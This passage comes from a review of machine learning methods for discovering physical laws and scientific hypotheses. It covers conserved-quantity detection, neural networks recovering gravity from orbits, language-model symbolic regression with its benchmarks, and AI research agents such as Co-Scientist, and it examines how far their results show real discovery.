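in under five seconds, which matches the textbook form apart from its overall scale. On two coupled oscillators, the method still predicted the later motion well after the researchers added random errors of about 5% of the amplitude.

### Counting conserved quantities

*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) counts a system's conserved quantities before looking for any formula. It treats each state of the system as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. Each independent conserved quantity confines the moving point to a surface with one dimension fewer. If the state has N variables and the trajectory fills a surface of dimension s, there are N − s conserved quantities.

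For a planet moving around a fixed sun in a plane, the state has four variables: two coordinates, x and y, and two velocities, vₓ and v_y. The planet repeats the same ellipse forever, so its trajectory is a closed curve with dimension 1. That leaves 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. In units where the planet's mass and the strength of the sun's pull are both 1, and r is the distance to the sun, they are:

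- the energy, ½(vₓ² + v_y²) − 1/r, which fixes the length of the ellipse
- the angular momentum, x·v_y − y·vₓ, which then fixes how narrow it is
- the direction of the Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun to the planet's closest approach and so fixes which way the ellipse lies

The only thing left to vary is where the planet is on the ellipse.

To measure the dimension, the method moves a point on the trajectory a short random distance, and a neural network pulls it back towards the surface. After thousands of these steps, the points have spread out along the surface but hardly at all in the directions that the conservation laws forbid. The number of forbidden directions is the number of conserved quantities.

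Liu and Tegmark tested their method on five simulated systems and found the right number of conserved quantities for each. They then used AI Feynman to look for formulas. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so they could choose what values the formula should take. They searched for one that equals 1 along one trajectory and 2 along another, which rules out trivial answers that are constant everywhere. They checked the formulas on a third trajectory.

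| System | Variables in the state | Conserved quantities | Formulas found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Planet and fixed sun | 4 | 3 | 2 (not the Runge–Lenz direction) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | for small swings only |
| Charged particle in a magnetic trap | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 6 | 5 (not the energy) |

Four of the six quantities for the three bodies are the position and velocity of their centre of mass, which are simple averages. The missing formulas are the harder ones, including the full energy of the double pendulum, which Schmidt and Lipson's program had found using data from a real device.

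The count equals the number of conservation laws only if the trajectory eventually covers every state those laws allow. When Liu and Tegmark released the double pendulum with both arms at about 65°, it happened to repeat a closed path, and the count rose from one to three. The length of the recording matters too. If gravity departs slightly from an inverse-square law, the orbit's ellipse slowly turns, and the Runge–Lenz direction looks conserved only until the turning becomes noticeable. Friction would cause a similar problem in a long recording of a real pendulum because it slowly drains the energy. Schmidt and Lipson's slope test works from moment to moment, so a slow energy loss should affect it less.

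The sequel, *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022), avoids the coverage problem by starting from the equations of motion instead of data. It trains several networks at once to satisfy the chain-rule condition and penalises them for learning the same quantity. A separate brute-force search then found formulas for 16 of 20 known conserved quantities. The condition contains no mechanics beyond the equations the user supplies, which supports the view that a search for conserved quantities need not presuppose Hamilton's equations.

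The method can also find quantities that physicists wouldn't normally call laws. An oscillator with friction loses energy and spirals in towards rest. Its path is a one-dimensional curve in the two-dimensional space of position and velocity, so the method counts 2 − 1 = 1 conserved quantity. This quantity combines the angle around the spiral with the logarithm of the distance from its centre, and it identifies which spiral the oscillator is on. At moderate friction the function was too irregular for the network to learn. Liu and colleagues count this failure as an advantage, because physicists want well-behaved quantities, and they reserve the term "conservation law" for quantities with further properties, such as being a sum of simple terms.

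### Networks that assume a conserved quantity

Hamiltonian neural networks, which Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, reverse the procedure. The network takes a position q and a momentum p and returns one number, H. The program then calculates the motion from Hamilton's equations,

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

and adjusts the network until this motion matches the data. By the chain rule, the rate of change of H is (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is always zero. The learned H is therefore conserved even if the network has learned the wrong function, apart from small errors in the numerical calculation. Lagrangian neural networks, which Miles Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2020, learn a Lagrangian instead. They work from positions and velocities, so the user doesn't have to know the right momenta.

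This assumption makes long predictions more stable, because small errors can't accumulate into a steady gain or loss of energy. But it also makes such a network poor evidence that a conserved quantity exists. A network trained on a pendulum with friction would still return an H that its own predicted motion conserves, and the only sign of a problem would be a poor fit to the data.

### What the coordinates contribute

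A recovered conserved quantity, such as the double pendulum's energy, is a composite variable. The fitted constants k₁ to k₅ reflect the arms' masses and lengths, which are intrinsic properties, but the program could work out that connection only after Schmidt and Lipson supplied these values.

The choice of coordinates affects how many conserved quantities there are to find. If a program receives the x and y positions of a simple pendulum's bob, measured from the pivot, and the two velocities, these four variables trace a closed curve. The curve has one dimension, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. They are the energy, the squared length of the rod, x² + y², and x·vₓ + y·v_y, which is always zero because the bob moves at right angles to the rod. If a person first converts the data to an angle and an angular velocity, the count is 2 − 1 = 1. Only the energy remains, because the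 person has already used the fact that the rod's length is fixed.

The choice of coordinates can also make a formula short enough to find. For the planet, Liu and colleagues added the distance r as a fifth variable because √(x² + y²) takes six symbols to write, which adds a lot of computation to a brute-force search. With r, the search found the energy and the angular momentum, but the formula for the Runge–Lenz vector was still too long to find.

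None of these formulas amounts to the general concept of energy, which applies to springs, pendulums and planets alike. Schmidt and Lipson moved towards it by reusing terms from the equations of simple devices in the search on the double pendulum. AI-Newton went further by extending one energy law to each new kind of force. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that someone still had to justify the equations their program found and explain in words what they meant.

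## Recovering gravity from orbits with neural networks

Newton's law of gravity relates forces and masses, but a record of the planets' positions contains neither. AI Feynman was given both as columns in its data table. Two groups have since trained neural networks on orbital data without those columns and looked for the law in what the networks had learned, but only one group found it.

### Masses as adjustable numbers

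Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took positions and velocities for every half hour from 1980 to 2013 from NASA's HORIZONS system. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for checking.

Their graph network is a neural network built around objects and the links between them. Each body is an object, and each of the 465 pairs of bodies is a link. The network predicts accelerations in three steps:

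1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and returns an arrow with a length and a direction.
2. The program assigns that arrow to one body and its exact opposite to the other.
3. It adds up the arrows on each body and divides the total by the body's number.

Training adjusts the small network and the number assigned to each body together until the predicted accelerations match the data. Only the ratios between these numbers matter, so Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's at 1.

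The design leaves almost no alternative to reading the arrows as forces and the numbers as masses, though nothing in the data labels them that way. Suppose two bodies have true masses m₁ and m₂, and the network gives them the numbers v₁ and v₂. Gravity accelerates the first body by Gm₂/r², so the arrow on it must have length v₁Gm₂/r². Likewise, the arrow on the second must have length v₂Gm₁/r². Step 2 makes the two lengths equal, so v₁/v₂ = m₁/m₂. The numbers must therefore be proportional to the masses, not to their squares or logarithms. SciNet's design had no such constraint, so its numbers could be mixtures of the usual variables.

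The learned numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average. The mean squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, which would put a typical acceleration about 4% off.

To get a formula, Lemos and colleagues ran PySR on 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. The inputs were the learned masses, the displacement and its length, and PySR could add, subtract, multiply and divide. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was

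**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. Dividing **r** by r³ gives a force that falls with the square of the distance. They then put this formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again, which cut the average error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose orbits drifted after several months.

The largest errors were in the masses of bodies that barely affect the motion of others. A planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a Venus ten times heavier would follow almost the same path. Its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, and Venus has no moon. Lemos and colleagues call such masses "unidentifiable".

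### What the graph network was given

| Assumption | How Lemos and colleagues built it in |
| --- | --- |
| Only relative positions matter (translational symmetry) | The network received displacements between bodies, not positions |
| No direction in space is special (rotational symmetry) | They rotated the data at random during training, which encourages this symmetry but doesn't guarantee it |
| Newton's second law | Acceleration is the total arrow divided by the body's number |
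| Newton's third law | The two arrows for each pair are exact opposites |
| Forces act between pairs and add up | There is one link per pair, and the program sums the arrows |

They also expressed distances and forces on logarithmic scales, and gave PySR the distance r as a ready-made input. They are open about all these choices. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) is less careful in claiming that such a network "naturally learns the equations of motion". The design already supplied most of the form of those equations, leaving the force's dependence on distance and mass to be found.

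The HORIZONS data are calculated positions, although Lemos and colleagues describe them as observations. NASA fits equations of motion, which include gravity, to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft, then computes the positions from those equations. The network therefore recovered the law of gravity from positions that NASA had calculated partly with that law.

Like symbolic regression, the network can't introduce a hidden entity. If Neptune were missing from the data, training could distort the masses it learns for the other bodies to compensate, but it could not add a planet.

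### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network without these assumptions would arrive at Newtonian mechanics by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable weights. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network learned to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

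In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To test whether the transformer relied on that state, Vafa and colleagues used their inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. This reveals which situations the network treats as alike.

The probe is easiest to follow on another of their examples, in which a piece moves left or right or stays put on a line of five squares. From square 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2. The procedure for a network already trained to predict moves is:

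1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of its final square.
3. Use the copy to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network keeps track of the square, sequences that end on the same square should get the same label, and those that end on different squares should often get different ones. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second. Yet its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

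For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the state by a simple formula that changed each time. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a small model that received the true state. The transformer should have given two orbits similar values whenever the oracle did, but it often gave different values to orbits in nearly the same state and similar values to orbits in very different states.

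They then trained the transformer to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and used PySR to look for a formula relating its predictions to the true masses and distances. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions.

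| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas show that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it used any other law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. PySR was probably fitting formulas to predictions that followed no law. All five samples came from the same trained network, and PySR returns its best formula even when there is no pattern to find. The second and fifth formulas always give values between 0.54 and 1, while planet masses in the simulations varied by a factor of up to 10,000.

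The test was also harder than it looks, because the transformer had little chance to learn the masses. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, and a planet like Jupiter moves its sun by only about 0.005 times the Earth–Sun distance, a third of the width of one bin. The transformer had to infer the masses from two labelled forces in each test system, while the oracle received them directly.

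Vafa and colleagues partly answered this objection by training a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions reveal the masses. It still failed to recover the law of gravity, and PySR's formula was m₁/eʳ. The objection also doesn't explain the errors in the direction of the predicted force arrows, because the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass.

In a smaller test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented. They had to fill in the remaining 440. Multiplying each known value by the squared distance would have given the same number every time, but most of the answers were poor. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

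### Moving a transformer towards Newton

Ziming Liu, who had earlier worked on AI Poincaré, and three co-authors looked for the cause of the failure in *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026). They first attributed it to the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any others until training connects them. They tested the original transformer with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. For the coordinates, the best match had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that can't place two bodies accurately can't calculate the distance between them or the inverse-square force that depends on it.

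More data or fewer bins improved the map. In simpler experiments with waves, doubling the number of bins required a little over twice as much data for a map of the same quality.

Liu and colleagues then gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the network worked from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted better than the best versions that used bins.

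The improved network still did not represent forces precisely when it could use 100 positions. The linear probes matched the ellipse's dimensions and the Runge–Lenz vector with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

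Two positions are enough for Newtonian mechanics because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

For example, a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull there is 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts Δt², or 0.04, from the first coordinate, which puts the planet back on the circle at (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions has to calculate something like this pull to predict the next one, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

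This is a success for a general-purpose network, but the task was easier than Vafa's or Lemos's. Every simulated sun had the same strength and sat at the same point, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network had no masses to learn. The researchers acknowledge that they had to know about forces to probe for them. They also did not test whether the network could apply its forces to a new task.

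Liu writes in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that Vafa's transformer had learned Kepler's laws rather than Newton's. The paper supports a narrower claim, because the network that fitted ellipses was a redesigned version, and the original transformer lacked an accurate map of space.

A similar result comes from JEPA-Anything, a system trained to predict in several unrelated fields. *AI离“理解万物”还有多远？* (衡宇, 2026) reports that researchers trained it on simulated positions and velocities of planets. In the relation they extracted, orbital frequency varied as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But any network that predicts orbits accurately has to get their periods right, so this agreement adds little evidence beyond the accurate predictions themselves.

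Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the next-position training but added physics in other ways. Training a transformer to also predict each planet's angular momentum reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 squared Earth–Sun distances. The researchers calculated the angular momentum from the simulated masses and velocities, so adding it as a training target gave the model extra information as well as a hint about what to learn.

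Force predictions improved less. With 25 labelled forces per orbit for training, the plain transformer's predicted forces had an average cosine of 0.337 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. The version with the most accurate force directions reached 0.544, or an angle of about 57°. It used positions relative to the star, and its training encouraged its internal numbers to change in step with each body's movement. Another version, which compared pairs of bodies, predicted force directions less accurately but had less than half as much forecasting error in the standard test. Christou and colleagues have not yet tested how the predicted force varies with mass.

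### What accurate prediction requires

Prediction training does not by itself explain the failure in Vafa's experiment. Lemos's network also learned only by prediction, although it predicted accelerations, and Liu's two-position network learned forces by predicting positions. The bins, the missing masses and the long context all made Newton's law harder to learn in Vafa's experiment. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes more pessimistically that current training objectives fail to recover the process that generated the data. That seems right for networks with few built-in assumptions, but the orbit experiments show that fairly general assumptions can change the outcome.

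Training a network to predict motion rewards only what improves its forecasts, and better engineering won't remove this limitation. In Liu's experiments, the Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the ellipse. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where paths can't be predicted by extending a simple curve.

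Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect in the board game Othello. When they trained move-predicting networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict moves and lost some of the rest.

Neither probing a network nor testing it on new tasks shows conclusively what it represents. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can find a quantity that a network's forecasts don't depend on, and that forecasts can depend on a quantity no linear probe finds. The 0.999 for forces therefore doesn't prove that Liu's network used them, although with only two positions it had few alternatives. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Freitas, 2026) found that a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan did represent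 streets and intersections, though others had taken its mistakes as evidence of an incoherent map. The mistakes came from interference between overlapping representations. Similarly, Vafa's results show that the orbit transformer did not readily use Newtonian state on new tasks, but not that it had no representation of that state.

The masses learned by Lemos and colleagues' network are the clearest gain from either experiment. Like BACON's conductance, mass is an intrinsic property that was not in the data. But the researchers supplied the idea that each body has one fixed number, and that dividing a force by this number gives an acceleration. Their design also assumed that inertial and gravitational mass are the same, which AI-Newton had to detect. If the two had been unrelated, the network could not have represented both.

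## Language models that propose equations and hypotheses

The networks in the orbit experiments learned from positions and accelerations. A large language model also learns from text, including textbooks that state the laws of orbits, so it can propose a formula before it receives any data. Its guesses are therefore far better than a genetic program's but, as with LaSR, it is hard to tell whether a correct guess came from the data.

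### A search loop around a language model

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, put a language model inside a search much like PySR's. One of their test problems was an oscillator with position x, velocity v and the acceleration

dv/dt = F sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx·e^(γx)

where t is time and the other letters are constants. The search repeats five steps:

1. A prompt describes the problem and the variables in words and shows the language model some earlier formulas. At the start there is only a simple linear one.
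2. The model writes four new formulas as short Python programs, with placeholders for the constants. One might be p₁ sin(p₂t) − p₃v − p₄x.
3. An ordinary optimiser adjusts the placeholders to fit the data.
4. The program scores each formula by its mean squared error and keeps the ones that beat the best so far.
5. The next prompt takes its examples from the stored formulas, favouring accurate and short ones.

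Leaving the constants to an optimiser greatly reduces the relative error, which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data. A relative error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is as bad as always guessing the average. On the oscillator, the full loop with GPT-3.5 reached about 0.0000002. The error rose to 0.38 when the model had to write the constants itself, and to 0.10 when the scores were not fed back to it.

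LLM-SR's search needed about 2,500 rounds, while the older programs ran for more than two million. Its formulas were also more accurate outside the range of the training data. On a simulated problem about bacterial growth, PySR's relative error outside that range was 1.01, and LLM-SR's was 0.004 with the better of two language models. The lead was much smaller on the only problem with real measurements, the stretching of aluminium, where the errors outside the training range were 0.13 for PySR and 0.05 for LLM-SR.

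The model's training text influences the first two steps. When the prompt describes the data as coming from an oscillator, the model proposes a driving force, a damping force and a restoring force, because textbooks divide the problem that way. A blind search would not favor this combination. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the description from the prompt, the results became considerably worse.

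### A benchmark meant to exclude recall

LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman equations within 20 rounds, which its developers took as a sign that the model was reciting equations it had memorized. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built LLM-SRBench, a benchmark of 239 problems that a model should not be able to answer from memory.

The first part, LSR-Transform, has 111 problems that rearrange Feynman equations. For example, the answer to one might be Newton's law of gravity solved for the distance instead of the force, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The second part, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, each of which combines familiar terms with invented ones. In an equation for how fast the concentration A of a reacting chemical changes, −kA is a familiar term and kA²/(1 + βA⁴) is an invented one. GPT-4o wrote the terms and judged whether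 they were new, and two experts checked that the results were plausible. One weakness is that terms written by one language model may be unusually easy for another to guess.

The benchmark's main score is the share of problems on which a system finds the true form of the equation, regardless of the constants. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with human markers in 94.6% of 130 cases. In 2025, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best score on the rearranged equations, 31.5%. The 28.1% that the paper reports for the synthetic problems comes from materials science alone, and the best scores in the other three fields ranged from 10% to 25%.

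### Agents that analyse the data first

In LLM-SR, the language model only writes formulas, and a fixed program does everything else. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) also lets the model write and run its own code to examine the data, for instance to see where the current formula goes wrong, and decide when to test a new formula. The model works for up to 25 turns, then starts again with the best formulas so far, up to 40 times.

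With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, SR-Scientist fitted 64% of the synthetic problems to within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% of its predictions. LLM-SR fitted 28% with the same model, and PySR fitted 29%. Most of the gain came from the code for examining the data, as the score fell to 36% without it. But the agent found the true equation for only 7% of the problems, or about 9 of the 129 in the released set, so most of its accurate formulas approximated the true equation without matching it.

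KeplerAgent, which Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, introduced, leaves the search itself to PySR and SINDy. The language model's job is to set them up. It looks at plots, runs a tool that searches for symmetries, and turns the findings into restrictions on the formula. Suppose a system of two variables behaves in the same way after any rotation of the plane. If its equations are linear, they must have the form

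dx/dt = ax − by
dy/dt = bx + ay

which leaves two coefficients to find instead of four. For PySR, the agent can supply a template such as f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃) if the third variable seems to act separately.

On the rearranged Feynman equations, PySR alone found the true form of 38%. One run of KeplerAgent with GPT-4o-mini found 35%, and the best of three runs found 42%. The agent's advantage there was mostly speed, at about 4 minutes a run compared with 41 for PySR. It did much better on ten systems of paired differential equations, finding 15 of the 20 equations from clean data, compared with 8 for PySR and 6 for LLM-SR. From noisy data, they found 9, 3 and 2, respectively. Yang and colleagues chose these systems because they often have symmetries to exploit, so the result shows what the tools can do when such structure is present.

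### Newer scores

Scores for numerical accuracy have risen quickly. *InsightSR* fits 80% of the rearranged equations to within 10%, compared with 50% for the best result in 2025. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) collects published results on the synthetic problems for data outside the training range.

| Search program | Language model | Median relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
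| FunctionEvolve | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PTB-Search | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| IGSR | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLM-SR | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LaSR | GPT-4o-mini | 1.5 |

The design of the search matters at least as much as the language model in these systems. FunctionEvolve and LLM-SR used the same model, but their errors differ by a factor of about 2.5 million. PTB-Search beat LLM-SR while using a far smaller model.

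A system would struggle to reach an error as low as FunctionEvolve's outside the training range without finding the true form or something very close to it. Errors of around 10⁻⁵ are weaker evidence that a system has done so. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which introduced IGSR, used GPT-5 to judge the results and found that the systems it compared recovered the true form in less than 10% of cases.

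### Invention or recall

Rearranging an equation does not always stop a language model from recognising it. Shojaee and colleagues had removed every rearranged problem that a language model could solve without data, yet GPT-4o-mini still solved 7% of the remaining ones from the description alone. *L2G-SR* (2026) reprints a more telling comparison, made with Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting the model directly gave a fit within 1% on 34.23% of the rearranged equations, the same share as LLM-SR's full search loop. On the synthetic problems, the loop did better than direct prompting in all four fields, for example 60% against 24% in materials science. The model probably recognises many of the rearranged equations, since searching did not improve its results on them.

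Xia and colleagues left the rearranged equations out of their tests for a similar reason. Their agent reached a very small error on nearly half of them in its first iteration. That evidence is less clear, because one iteration allowed the agent up to 25 turns of work on the data.

Hiding the variable names is a more direct check. *LLM-ACES* (2026) replaced the names in a set of differential equations with labels such as x₀ and x₁, and the problems became significantly harder for the model, Qwen3-32B. The paper also treats the model's exact recovery of 31 of 120 Feynman equations (26%) as a sign of recall. That inference is doubtful, because PySR, which isn't trained on text and so can't recall the equations, found the true form of 36% of the 120 in the *SRCO* tests.

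Remembering known formulas helps little when the formulas to be found are random. *SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this with randomly generated formulas, labelled with the names of physical quantities whose units fit. GPT-5.5, prompted directly, predicted accurately on 34% of them, and PySR on 51%. A language model that Yao and colleagues trained for the task reached 44% without any search, and 43% when names and units were left out of its training. The large benefit of descriptions in LLM-SR therefore seems to depend on the problem resembling known science. Real discoveries often do resemble it, so being able to use descriptions is valuable, but it should help least with a law unlike any in the literature.

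Like other tests of symbolic regression, these accept only a formula whose variables are columns in the supplied data. A language model could say that the growth data suggest an unmeasured toxin, but that would not raise its score.

### Hypotheses in words

A hypothesis written in ordinary language doesn't have this restriction, because it can refer to things that are not in any table. Google's Co-Scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, produces hypotheses of this kind. A scientist types in a research goal, and several copies of the Gemini model with different instructions work on it:

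- **Generate.** One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by writing out imaginary debates between experts.
- **Review.** Another checks each hypothesis for errors and looks for earlier work that already contains it.
- **Rank.** A third compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate, and updates a rating like those of chess players. A win against a highly rated hypothesis counts for more.
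- **Refine.** Another combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. A summary of the common criticisms goes back to all the agents.

A tournament can only show which hypothesis is better than the others. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns about the same problem in statistics, where rescaling the models' probabilities to add up to one can hide the need for a new hypothesis if every model predicts the data badly. Laboratory tests are therefore much better evidence than high ratings.

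In the first tests, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and experts helped choose which to try. Several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, including binimetinib, a melanoma drug, and KIRA6, an experimental compound that researchers had not proposed for this cancer before. In a second project, on scarring of the liver, Co-Scientist proposed three groups of proteins as drug targets, all of which control which genes are active. Drugs against two of the three reduced signs of scarring in small laboratory-grown liver tissues. Neither project's laboratory experiments tested whether the drugs help patients.

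These hypotheses are new claims about which known drugs, proteins and diseases affect one another. Such claims can be valuable, but they are closer to new facts about existing concepts than to new concepts.

The third case is the best known. A group at Imperial College London had spent years working out how one family of DNA segments spreads between different species of bacteria. The segments build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to get into a cell, and the group had found that they take tails from many different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Before the group published this finding, José Penadés, who led the work, asked Co-Scientist how the segments spread, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the finding. But Co-Scientist had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had already shown that the segments take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to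 infer that taking tails from different viruses would let the segments enter different species. Human experts had missed that step for some time, so it was a real inference, but it used only published concepts.

Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse announced in 2025, also has experimental support. To treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin suggested helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. The glaucoma drug ripasudil had the desired effect on cells in a dish, which again linked a known drug to a known process.

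Sakana AI's AI Scientist does machine learning research, where a program can run the experiments itself. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, put the cost at $6 to $15 per paper and report that a second version produced the first fully machine-written paper to pass peer review at a workshop. According to Aguilar and Aguirre, the system's ideas often come from splitting a variable, changing a processing step or adding a component to a model. Splitting a variable can be an important conceptual step, as when physicists separated heat from temperature. Aguilar and Aguirre object that the system gives no formal account of what its new concepts mean or how they relate to others.

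Li and colleagues think the results of such systems remain limited because language models struggle to judge whether their own findings are correct or important. Their program avoids this difficulty by applying an LLM-SR-style loop to cosmology algorithms, where simulations can measure any improvement.

### How agents treat evidence

An agent can reach a correct hypothesis through unsound reasoning. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning directly in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. They tested each model in two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's requests to tools and return the results.

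Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required testing hypotheses. In one of the latter, the agent had a limited amount of liquid and had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for colours. In another, it had to work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

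The researchers then took a sample of traces, the written records of an agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked the connections between steps. On 25 traces that people also labelled, its annotations matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
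| It stated a hypothesis without a test for it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which the pattern occurs, not the share of evidence that agents ignored, so a single unused result in a long trace may be enough for the trace to count. The rate was 60% on the tasks that required hypotheses and highest, at 82%, on the procedural tasks, where an unused result often does no harm. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no refutation to respond to. The study gives no figures for human scientists on the same tasks.

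Other results support the main finding without relying on these labels. On the two chemistry tasks that required hypotheses, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% at the hardest level. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of a successful run. This improved performance on procedural tasks, but performance on the chemistry tasks improved only when agents received nearly the whole run.

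All three models are now well behind the best ones. In the study's analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%, so newer models should solve more of the tasks. It is less certain that they handle evidence better. The stronger models in the study proposed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but their steps were connected in much the same pattern as those of the weaker models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and only repeating the study with current models would settle the question.

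Scaffolds may also help more than the study implies. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent with only a planning step never explicitly revised a belief, while an agent whose protocol required it to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs did so regularly. However, an agent can record a revised belief without reasoning well from it.

The tasks also provide little evidence about whether machines can find new concepts. The agents had to discover which ions were in the solution or how the resistors were connected, but the tasks established from the start that the answer would consist of ions or resistors.

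### Do experts find the ideas new?

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford ran the largest blind comparison of machine and human research ideas. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write ideas and others to review them. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the machine's ideas averaged about 5.6 for novelty and the human ones about 4.8. Reviewers rated the machine's ideas slightly lower for feasibility. The human writers had limited time, and many did not submit their best idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the machine generated were distinct.

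In 2025 the same team tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or the machine. Scores fell much further for the machine's ideas than for the human ones on novelty, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. A proposal can sound original because it leaves out the details that would show it to be impractical or ordinary.

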